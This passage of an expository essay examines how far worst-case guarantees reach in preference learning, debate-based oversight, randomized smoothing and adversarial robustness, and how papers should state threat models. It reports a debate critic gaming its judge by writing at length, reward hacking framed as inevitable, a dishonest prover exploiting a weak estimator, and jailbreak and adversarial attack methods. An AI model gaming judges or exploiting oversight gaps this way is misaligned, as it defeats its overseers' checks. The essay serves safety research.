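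Training has worked better with a simpler debate, in which a critic attacks a solution and a weaker model judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Gemini model trained this way peaked at 74.7% accuracy on mathematics problems, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when trained on the correct answers. The critic gave no probabilities and didn't test how sensitive the solution was, so the result doesn't bear directly on either theorem. In early runs without a length limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, and the researchers had to cap its critiques at 150 words.

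## How far a guarantee extends beyond its class

An opponent outside a guarantee's comparison class may still behave much like one inside it. If their behavior is similar enough, part of the guarantee also applies to the outside opponent.

### The total variation bound

Take a policy p that earns at least v against every member of a class Q, with payoffs between 0 and 1. The simplest way to compare an outsider with a member is the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one policy into the other. For two policies q and q′ on one prompt, it is

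> TV(q, q′) = ½ · the sum over responses y of |q(y) − q′(y)|.

If q answers "yes" 90% of the time and q′ answers "yes" 70% of the time, and both otherwise answer "no", the distance between them is 0.2. Identical policies have a distance of 0, and policies that never give the same response have a distance of 1. With several prompts, the distance is the average over prompts.

If the distance between q and q′ is d, their random draws can be linked so that the two responses match except with probability d. When they match, p earns the same against both. When they don't, p earns at most 1 less against q′. So

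> payoff of p against q′ ≥ v − d.

This bound can help where a bound based on KL divergence fails. The raw win-rate bound for Nash learning gives no guarantee against an opponent that ever uses a response outside the reference policy's support. Suppose the reference policy and the trained policy always answer y1, while a rival answers y2 in 5% of cases and y1 otherwise, and raters prefer y2 to y1 90% of the time. The rival's KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite, but its total variation distance is only 0.05, so the trained policy wins at least 45% of the time. Its actual win rate is 48%.

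The bound guarantees nothing in the two-prompt example, where the outsider is a policy that can read the prompt. The outsider's distance from a policy that answers a with probability p is 1 − p on the first prompt and p on the second, so the average is 1/2 for every p. The guaranteed win rate is therefore 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, although the true win rate is 1/4.

The bound is too pessimistic here because it allows for each changed response to turn a win into a loss. In this example, a change in the opponent's response only turns a win into a tie or a tie into a loss, which is half as large a drop. Correcting for this gives a bound of 1/2 − 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4, which is exact. But the correction requires knowing how raters would judge the outsider's responses, and this is usually unknown outside the class.

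Long responses are a bigger problem. If a rival has a 1% chance at each token of choosing a word that the other policy would never use, the distance between them passes 1/2 after 69 tokens and reaches 0.87 after 200. A rival that opens every response with its own greeting is at distance 1 from every policy that doesn't, even if raters ignore greetings. The bound is mainly useful for a policy outside the class that behaves identically to a member most of the time, such as a model that behaves normally in 99% of its responses.

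### Slopes and cliffs

The guarantees from preference learning and image smoothing weaken in different ways.

| Guarantee | Measure of distance | How the guarantee falls | Where it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash learning, penalty weight τ | KL divergence from the reference policy | By τ per unit | 1/(2τ) units outside the 50% ball, or at any response outside the support |
| Fixed dataset, disagreement ε | Coverage, C | By 2√(Cε) | C = 1/(16ε) |
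| Randomized smoothing | Euclidean distance | Not at all inside the certified radius | At the radius |

Nash learning is the only method in which a single policy's guarantee weakens gradually as rivals become more distant, because the same equilibrium policy has a bound against both near and distant rivals. In the method of Gupta and colleagues, the developer chooses C before training. The guarantee weakens gradually as the chosen C increases, but a policy trained for C = 25 has no guarantee against an opponent covered at C = 100 but not at C = 25. Total variation partly fills this gap by extending the guarantee to opponents close to covered ones. If the lemma guarantees 40% against covered opponents, an outsider that follows a covered policy in 95% of its responses can lower this to no less than 35%.

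The guarantee in randomized smoothing ends abruptly because the prediction is decided by majority vote. In the earlier example, the minimum share of noisy copies classified as A falls smoothly with distance, from 99% at the original input to 50% at the certified radius of 1.16 and 25% at a distance of 1.5. Once that minimum drops below half, class A could lose the vote, so the prediction is no longer guaranteed.

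Smoothing also shows how noise can make total variation useful. Without noise, two images that differ by one step in one pixel are different inputs, so the total variation distance between them is 1. With noise, the distributions of their noisy copies overlap, so the distance is less than 1. In the example, the total variation bound alone would certify a radius of about 0.66. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues certifies 1.16 because it also uses the shape of the noise.

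Adversarial training has no curve of this kind because it isn't based on a theorem. A developer can measure how well a network withstands larger perturbations, but the result applies only to the attacks tested.

### An opponent with too much computation

Total variation distance is a poor measure when the class limits computation. An opponent with an ordinary computer can't exploit a rock-paper-scissors player whose moves come from a secure cipher. But over a long match, a cipher with a short key can produce only a tiny share of the possible sequences, so the total variation distance between its moves and truly random ones is almost 1.

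Total variation counts every difference that a test could detect, however long the test takes. The soundness proof for prover-estimator debate only requires Bob's probabilities to pass the tests that Alice could run.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an obfuscated argument in which one of q sub-claims is false, and Bob gives each a 1/q chance of being the false one. If q is 100, Alice will almost certainly pick a true sub-claim, and Bob's estimate for it is off by one percentage point. If she does the same again, the error shrinks to a hundredth of a point.

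Suppose Alice has an ability that Bob's design didn't allow for, such as a fast way to factor large numbers, and can find the false sub-claim. Bob has given it a 99% chance of being true. She says this is too high, follows the error down to the last level, and collects nearly the whole final stake of 1 when the human rejects the last sub-claim. If she can do this on 1% of questions, it adds about 0.01 to her average payoff. In the example with ρ = 4 and three levels, honesty guaranteed only 1/256, or about 0.004.

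The theorem holds for any class of provers, so in principle a suitable Bob exists for the stronger Alice too. The danger is that a developer underestimates Alice and relies on a Bob built for a weaker Alice.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids this problem by allowing the dishonest debater unlimited computation. If the honest debater has too little, the guarantee can weaken gradually. In the simplest protocol, if Bob is honest but only has time to check a random 60% of Alice's steps, he still catches a false conclusion at least 60% of the time.

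### When the class is too wide

Adding alternatives to the class can lower the best available guarantee but never raise it, and the policy that achieves that guarantee may be useless. For example, a chat model that refuses every request is safe against all jailbreaks, and a classifier that always gives the same answer resists every perturbation.

Steinhardt (2012) gives a more general example in *Beyond Bayesians and Frequentists*. The world is in one of N states, and an agent can do nothing, for a payoff of 0, or choose a number from 1 to N. The payoff is -1 if the number matches the state and 1 otherwise. An agent that maximizes its worst-case payoff does nothing, because any number it chooses could match the state. With 1,000 equally likely states, choosing any number would give an average payoff of 0.998.

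Steinhardt deliberately leaves out randomization, but an agent that picks its number at random earns an expected 0.998 in every state, as long as the state is fixed before the draw. So the useless policy is optimal only against an opponent who sees the number before choosing the state.

Other worst cases are the same for every action, which leaves nothing to optimize. A reader of the essay pointed out that if the class contains all possible worlds, it contains one in which "rocks fall, everyone dies" whatever anyone does. That world is the worst case for every action.

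In machine learning, the corresponding obstacle is the "no free lunch" theorem. If the correct labels for unseen inputs can be anything at all, training data gives no information about them, and no learner can guarantee better predictions than guessing. A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* used this to argue that worst-case problems in machine learning are usually impossible. Another replied that low regret is still achievable. Regret measures how much worse a learner does than the best member of a fixed set of alternatives, so a learner can have low regret and still predict badly if all the alternatives do.

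Even a regret bound can be too loose to rule anything out. The weighted majority algorithm combines the predictions of n experts, and if the best expert makes m mistakes, the algorithm makes at most about 2.41 · (m + log₂ n), whatever the data. A commenter on *Seq Rerun The Weighted Majority Algorithm* applied this bound to two experts who always disagree, one of whom is right 59 times in 100. That expert makes 41 mistakes, so the bound allows the algorithm 101 mistakes in 100 predictions.

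If the best guarantee over a wide class is too low, the developer needs either a better policy or another true assumption that shrinks the class. Gupta and colleagues shrank the class by barring the opponent from using a response that nobody had compared.

### Agreeing on all human values

The same difficulty arises in deciding what an AI system should value. Nayebi models alignment as a conversation among N agents, some human and some artificial, about M objectives. Each objective assigns a score between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states. The agents start with different beliefs and partial knowledge, and exchange messages until their expected scores on every objective differ by at most ε. The model allows a small probability that they fail to reach this agreement.

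The basic lower bounds assume that agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, and that messages arrive intact. Nayebi reasons that if agreement is hard to reach even then, it can only be harder in practice. In the table, ν is the initial distance between the agents' beliefs, and the bounds omit constant factors.

| Restriction on the conversation | Bits the agents must exchange, at least |
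|---|---|
| None | MN² · log(1/ε) |
| Beliefs must end up less than half as far apart as ν | MN² · (ν + log(1/ε)) |
| Each bit shifts likelihoods by a limited factor, and the agents first build shared starting beliefs in a prescribed way | MN² · (Dν + log(1/ε)) |

The last bound also requires the agents' initial knowledge to fit together in a particular pattern.

The first bound is modest for most numbers one might put into it, although Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is "inherently intractable". With 1,000 objectives, ten agents and an ε of 1%, it comes to about 660,000 bits, less than many photographs take up. It becomes prohibitive if M, the number of objectives, is astronomically large. That would happen if every state needed its own objective, since a world described by 100 yes-or-no features has about 10^30 states.

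The third bound is more worrying, because D can be that large even when M is small. With two agents, one objective and a ν of 0.1, the bound is about 5 × 10^29 bits. But it applies only to conversations of the prescribed kind.

All of these bounds are for the worst case. The proofs construct objectives and beliefs that are hard to agree on, but don't show that human values are among them. If a few principles account for most of what people value, M may be small.

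In another result, agents with limited computation learn about one another's beliefs by sampling. If two agents differ only about something very rare, they may need on the order of 1/ν samples before they send a single message, or about a hundred million samples when the difference ν is one in a hundred million. In the hardest construction, the number grows exponentially with D. Nayebi infers from this that reward hacking, in which a system exploits errors in its measure of success, is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. The result shows that sampling can miss rare states, but not that a trained system would find and exploit them.

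Nayebi also proves that perfectly rational agents can always reach agreement, with a number of messages of order

> MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²),

where δ is the allowed chance of failure. This is manageable if M, N and D are small and the tolerances are not too strict. Nayebi therefore recommends agreeing on a short list of values, concentrating oversight on the situations where failure would be most serious, and designing conversations that exploit the structure of the task. A follow-up paper proposes such a list for corrigibility, a system's willingness to accept correction. Each of these remedies narrows what the guarantee has to cover.

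### Whether a restricted worst case is a disguised average

Researchers who have to narrow the class must choose which alternatives to leave out, and they often leave out the ones they consider unlikely. One could object that the result is in effect an average case that assigns zero probability to everything outside the class. A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* comes close to this view, arguing that brute-force search already solves the unrestricted problem, so progress requires moving to average-case evaluation.

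Decision theory offers some support. Steinhardt cites the complete class theorem, under which, for any decision procedure, there is one that does at least as well in every case and is optimal on average for some set of prior probabilities. But this doesn't settle the matter, as rock-paper-scissors shows. Suppose a win earns 1, a tie 1/2 and a loss nothing. Against opponents limited to rock and scissors, playing rock two thirds of the time and paper one third guarantees an average of 2/3. If the opponent plays rock two thirds of the time and scissors one third, "always rock", "always paper" and the mixture all average 2/3. If that opponent switches to scissors alone, "always paper" earns nothing, while the mixture still averages 2/3. A procedure can therefore be optimal on average without having the mixture's guarantee.

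The objection applies to several of the guarantees. Nash learning usually averages over prompts, soundness in prover-estimator debate is averaged over questions, and the estimate behind SmoothLLM's revised certificate is averaged over suffixes. An attacker who can choose the prompt, question or suffix may do much better than the average. The objection doesn't apply to a certified radius, which holds for every perturbation in the ball, however rare.

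Computer scientists also have methods that explicitly combine worst-case and average-case analysis. Spielman and Teng introduced one in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* to explain why the simplex method, a standard optimization algorithm, is fast in practice despite being very slow in the worst case. An adversary chooses the input, then random noise of size σ perturbs it. As σ approaches zero, this becomes worst-case analysis, and for very large σ it becomes average-case analysis.

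*Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021) describes a more general version in which the adversary chooses a probability distribution from a permitted family. An adaptive adversary can make each choice after seeing how the algorithm handled earlier inputs. *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (2020) covers related models in which nature draws a random input and an adversary can alter it only in specified ways.

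For a chat model, such a family might contain every distribution that makes no prompt more than 1,000 times as likely as in ordinary use. If a model fails on one ordinary prompt in 100 million, its failure rate under any of these distributions is at most one in 100,000. This is a worst-case guarantee over distributions, but it doesn't protect against a user who knows a prompt that causes failure and types it in, because no noise changes the prompt.

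The opposing view is that every worst case rests on assumptions, so it matters whether those assumptions are true. Steinhardt says that an algorithm optimizes for the worst case relative to the assumptions built into it, which are probably fewer than its designer holds. In a discussion under *Proveably safe self driving cars*, a commenter suggested renaming the field "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. The post's author adopted the idea and changed the title.

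People can still disagree about whether an assumption is fair. A commenter on Steinhardt's essay objected that worst-case analysis often lets the adversary read everything about an agent except its random numbers. Steinhardt replied that the distinction is real, because an agent can hide its random numbers but can't usefully promise that the rest of its behaviour is unpredictable.

The same certified radius is useful against an attacker who can interfere with a sensor only slightly, but nearly irrelevant against one who can upload any image. Researchers measured SmoothLLM's original assumption and found that it did not hold.

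An assumption behind a worst-case guarantee has to hold even against an opponent who knows about it and looks for exceptions. In Go, the assumption that ring-shaped groups of stones don't arise would have held in nearly every game KataGo played against itself, but an attacker deliberately steered KataGo into positions that contained them.

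## How a paper should state its comparison class

Security researchers call a stated comparison class a threat model and have fairly detailed conventions for writing one. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask anyone who proposes a defence to describe the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. The goal might be to get a malicious file past a malware detector, and the capabilities might include changing each pixel of an image by a small amount. They argue that without this description, a claim of robustness is usually either impossible to falsify or trivially false, because an attacker with no limits could edit the network's weights.

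Stating the class also settles what would refute the claim. If a paper claims robustness to changes with an L2 norm of at most 1.5, an attack with a larger norm doesn't refute that claim, though it may show that the defence has little practical use.

Carlini and colleagues follow cryptographers in assuming that the attacker knows everything about how the defence works, except for secrets that the defender can easily replace and an attacker can't work out by sending queries. Randomized smoothing meets this standard because it draws new noise each time, but adding the same random vector to every output does not, because an attacker can compare the outputs with the expected ones to work out the vector and subtract it. Athalye and colleagues found that papers often used the same word for different threat models, so labels such as "black-box" are too vague to describe an attacker's knowledge.

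Carlini and colleagues also recommend counting success separately for each input. Suppose two attacks each fool a network on 30% of images, but never on the same ones. Reporting either attack alone gives an accuracy of 70%. Letting the attacker choose between them for each image gives 40%, which is the relevant figure if attackers can try both.

An appendix to *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) shows why the checklist comes with a warning against following it mindlessly. The appendix's entry under "State a precise threat model" lists things the defence doesn't use, such as a denoiser or masked gradients, but doesn't state the comparison class because it leaves out what an attacker may change.

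### Attack sets that match no attacker

A paper can state its comparison class precisely and still choose the wrong one. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found that well over fifty papers on defences used nearly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only within a small distance. Many of these papers cited security as their motive, but Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find a convincing real case in which an attacker had to make an undetectable change to a given input.

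Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the video or film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind. Spammers write their messages from scratch, so they have no original input to stay close to.

The rule about the starting image also matters, because an attacker who may choose any image can skip the perturbation and submit unaltered images until the network gets one wrong. The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench misclassifies 6.32% of unaltered images, so this would take about 16 attempts on average. Gilmer and colleagues point out that many defences make this attack easier by increasing the error rate on unaltered images.

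They also tested a handwritten-digit classifier that Madry and colleagues had trained and that nobody had broken within its stated limits. The classifier's accuracy fell to 0% when the attacker could change any background pixels away from the digit. Drawing a line across the image at random typically produced an error within about six attempts. Both attacks left the digit readable, and neither contradicted the original claim.

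Carlini and colleagues accept that the small-distance rules are "highly limited", but defend them as a useful first test because a network that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. This argument supports conclusions only about networks that fail the test. Gilmer and colleagues note that the best solutions to the small-distance problem don't seem to carry over to other threat models.

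Ian Goodfellow, an author of both papers, suggests evaluating a defence according to how often attackers will be present. In one comparison, a defended model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers of the specified kind were present at least 7.1% of the time. A developer can use a figure like this to decide whether the class is relevant, but can't decide that from accuracy under attack alone.

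### Stating the attacker's budget

"Every polynomial-time attacker" is a precise class, but it gives no figure for any particular system. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1997), in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, analysed encryption in a form that does. A typical statement in this style is:

> Every attacker who runs for at most t steps and obtains at most q encryptions, totalling at most μ bits, has an advantage of at most ε.

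The advantage measures how much better than guessing the attacker can do, for example at telling which of two messages someone encrypted.

Cipher block chaining, a common way of encrypting long messages in short blocks, shows why the numbers are useful. With 64-bit blocks, the bound on the attacker's advantage includes a term of roughly σ²/2^64, where σ is the number of blocks encrypted with one key. It is about one in 17 million after 8 megabytes of data and one in 1,000 after a gigabyte. After 34 gigabytes, the bound guarantees nothing. Bellare and colleagues also found attacks that match their bounds, so the declining guarantee reflects a real weakness, not just a loose proof.

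Two definitions of security can be equivalent up to polynomial factors but differ in strength once you calculate the actual bounds. Suppose converting a guarantee from one definition to the other multiplies the bound on an attacker's advantage by the number of queries. With a billion queries, a bound of one in a trillion becomes one in a thousand.

Alignment papers rarely have theorems this exact, but they can still report the resources an attacker used. A jailbreak that works on 1% of independent attempts will work at least once in 100 attempts 63% of the time, so a success rate means little without the number of attempts. Small differences in resources matter less. Athalye and colleagues say that a defence is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. A cryptographer would agree, because a factor of ten corresponds to less than four bits of key length.

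### Standards for AI safety claims

Recent reporting standards for AI safety mostly concern tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a checklist for reporting how AI developers evaluate a model's chemical and biological abilities. Its items include which safety measures were active during testing and how the testers adapted their elicitation (their efforts to bring out the model's full ability). *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the checklist to three developers' reports from spring 2025, which predate the standard.

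These details matter because "the model can't help someone make a weapon" is a claim about every prompt and tool a user might try. A test covers only what the testers tried, so their description of how they elicited the model's capabilities is the closest thing to a comparison class for the claim.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) argues that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, should set requirements for published claims about highly capable models that are likely to influence regulation, standards or purchasing. These include claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability "under a stated evaluation regime" and claims that a safety measure is adequate. For one type of claim, the paper lists the reward model and evaluation pipeline among the materials outsiders need, and notes that developers almost never release them.

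Releasing materials lets others repeat a result, but it doesn't show them how far the result extends. Someone could reproduce every experiment with Nash-MD and still believe that it beats any competing policy.

### What to name

The guarantees in preference learning, robustness and debate suggest seven things that a worst-case claim should name:

1. The class, in the units that the proof or test uses, with an example of something just outside it. "Up to six replaced tokens, but no insertions" is clear, while "adversarial variants" is not.
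2. The order of moves and what the opponent sees before acting, such as the actual move or only its probabilities.
3. Whether the authors proved the worst case, bounded it or only searched for it.
4. Whether the bound holds for each input or on average, and if on average, over which distribution.
5. The slack and the probability of failure, as numbers for a realistic case.
6. Any assumption that nobody can check on the deployed system, such as SmoothLLM's assumption about how quickly attacks stop working.
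7. Whether the opponents that the developer expects fall inside the class.

The last item requires judgment, and authors may not know who will use their work. They can still name one plausible opponent inside the class and one outside it. If they can't think of a plausible opponent inside it, the paper should say so.

### Four claims rewritten

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* describes a policy preferred over "any competing policy". Once the KL penalty is taken into account, the theorem supports this:

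With an exact preference model and tabular policies, Nash-MD converges to a policy that, on each prompt, wins at least half the time against every policy whose KL divergence from the reference model is no larger than its own. This comparison class may exclude rivals trained from other models.

For adversarial training, the preprint by Madry and colleagues offered protection against "any adversary". A current version, using RobustBench's figure for their entry, would be:

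> The network correctly classifies 44% of CIFAR-10 test images under the strongest attack known in 2026. This attack uses full knowledge of the network and can change each pixel value by at most 8/255. A better attack could lower the figure, which does not cover rotated images or stickers.

Cheng and colleagues claimed robustness to "all adversarial variants within a provable radius" for their text certificate. Their proof certifies nothing at the main setting, where the model sees 70% of the user's tokens, so an accurate claim has to describe a different setting:

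> If the model sees a random 10% of a 100-token request in each sample and refuses every time, then no attacker can reverse the refusal by replacing six or fewer tokens, barring sampling error. This guarantee does not cover added or deleted words. Accuracy on MMLU is 34%.

The fourth claim comes from prover-estimator debate, whose authors describe the honest estimator's computation as comparable to the prover's. This makes it sound as if one estimator of moderate size could oversee any prover. The soundness half of the theorem says:

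> If human judgments are correct, then for each prover in a fixed class there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average payoff across questions at most η above what its share of correct answers earns. Different provers may need different estimators, and the theorem gives no efficient way to find them.

The rewrites are 46 to 54 words long, about a quarter of a 200-word abstract. They don't include all seven items. The length of training for Nash-MD and the value of η, for example, can go next to the theorems.

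Precise wording can also make a result look better. The October 2026 protocol by Li and colleagues has a single checking procedure that works against every opponent and on every question it covers. The phrase "honest debaters win" would hide this advantage because it describes both debate protocols equally well.

### Why computational assumptions need a date

Some guarantees depend on what an opponent can't compute. The protocol by Chen and colleagues for checking a single AI system covers only cheaters limited to polynomial time, and the standard example of an obfuscated argument works only if nobody can factor a large number. Such assumptions can fail, sometimes without much warning.

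The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that any algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula of a certain simple form can be made true, needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero, where n is the number of variables. Many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed this hypothesis or a stronger version. In October 2026, an algorithm from OpenAI refuted both versions, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity.

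In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow listed the strong version among several assumptions that computer scientists would probably not disprove "in the near future". This was reasonable, and it held for ten years. But anyone who read that sentence in November 2026 without knowing its date would have been misled.

Two other standard assumptions fell at about the same time. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch published notes from two years earlier that described all three as widely believed. One was that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes about n² steps, but Anthropic's new algorithm takes about n^1.9992. Gasarch suggests assuming n^1.5 instead, "at least until AI gives" a slightly faster algorithm.

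For a list of a billion numbers, the lower exponent saves less than 2% of the work, even ignoring overhead. The algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis has even less practical effect. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that it tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. No computer could store a larger input. A concrete assumption, such as "no one can solve this 500-variable formula in 2^80 steps", may therefore hold even though the general hypothesis is false.

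The refutation also doesn't by itself make factoring easy. Fortnow notes that a false hypothesis can still have true consequences, and that the algorithm gives nothing new for several other hard problems because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The same is true of factoring. Long multiplication of two 1,024-bit numbers involves more than a million products of single bits, so a direct translation has over a million variables. At that size the new algorithm tries every combination of values, which is far slower than trying every possible factor. Factoring algorithms much faster than exponential had existed for decades, so the difficulty of factoring never depended on this hypothesis.

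A month later, false rumours spread that AI had broken RSA, the encryption system based on factoring. The actual result concerned newer systems designed to resist quantum computers. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic published a faster quantum attack on two of these standards, but that the attack would still need far more operations than there are atoms in the universe. Three accompanying papers supported the security of such systems.

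A paper that relies on a computational assumption should state the problem and its size, how much computation the opponent may use, and how much the best attack known on a given date requires. When a new algorithm appears, readers can then check whether it lets the opponent solve the problem within that limit. They can't check this if the paper says only "assuming standard hardness assumptions."

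### Whether the theorem is enough

Many researchers would find these requirements excessive, because the theorem already states the class and specialists know that "any policy" means any policy in the formal setup. They would also object that long qualifications can hide what is new. This last objection has some merit, since the rewritten debate claim takes two readings to understand, and a reader from outside the field may give up on it.

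The wording of the comparison class often changes between a theorem and its abstract, as it did in *COMAL*. Even the theorem can give a careful reader the wrong class, as the one by Cheng and colleagues does by claiming more than its proof supports.

Claims change again when other papers cite them, even papers by specialists. Lang and colleagues, and Cai and colleagues in their survey, described the regularized equilibrium in terms that hold only without the penalty, although they understand the penalty.

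Carlini and colleagues give an example from security. Carlini and Wagner had tested defences against an attacker who didn't know the defence existed, solely to show that some defences failed even then. They later regretted not making this purpose explicit, and asked others to stop citing their paper as support for assuming such a weak attacker. The experiment was sound, but because the paper didn't state its purpose clearly, readers could use it to justify the practice it was meant to discredit.

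Good wording can be short. Madry and colleagues added only three words when they changed "any adversary" to "a well-defined class of adversaries". The new phrase doesn't define the class, but readers can see that there is one to look up. This matters because many of the people who use safety claims, such as regulators and buyers, will read only the abstract.

A developer might also worry that stating the class tells attackers where to look. Cullen and colleagues raise this concern about publishing certified radii. Carlini and colleagues would answer that a defence shouldn't depend on the attacker's ignorance. Some details, such as the questions in a test of biological knowledge, are dangerous for other reasons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends giving these to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishing that body's statement in the report.
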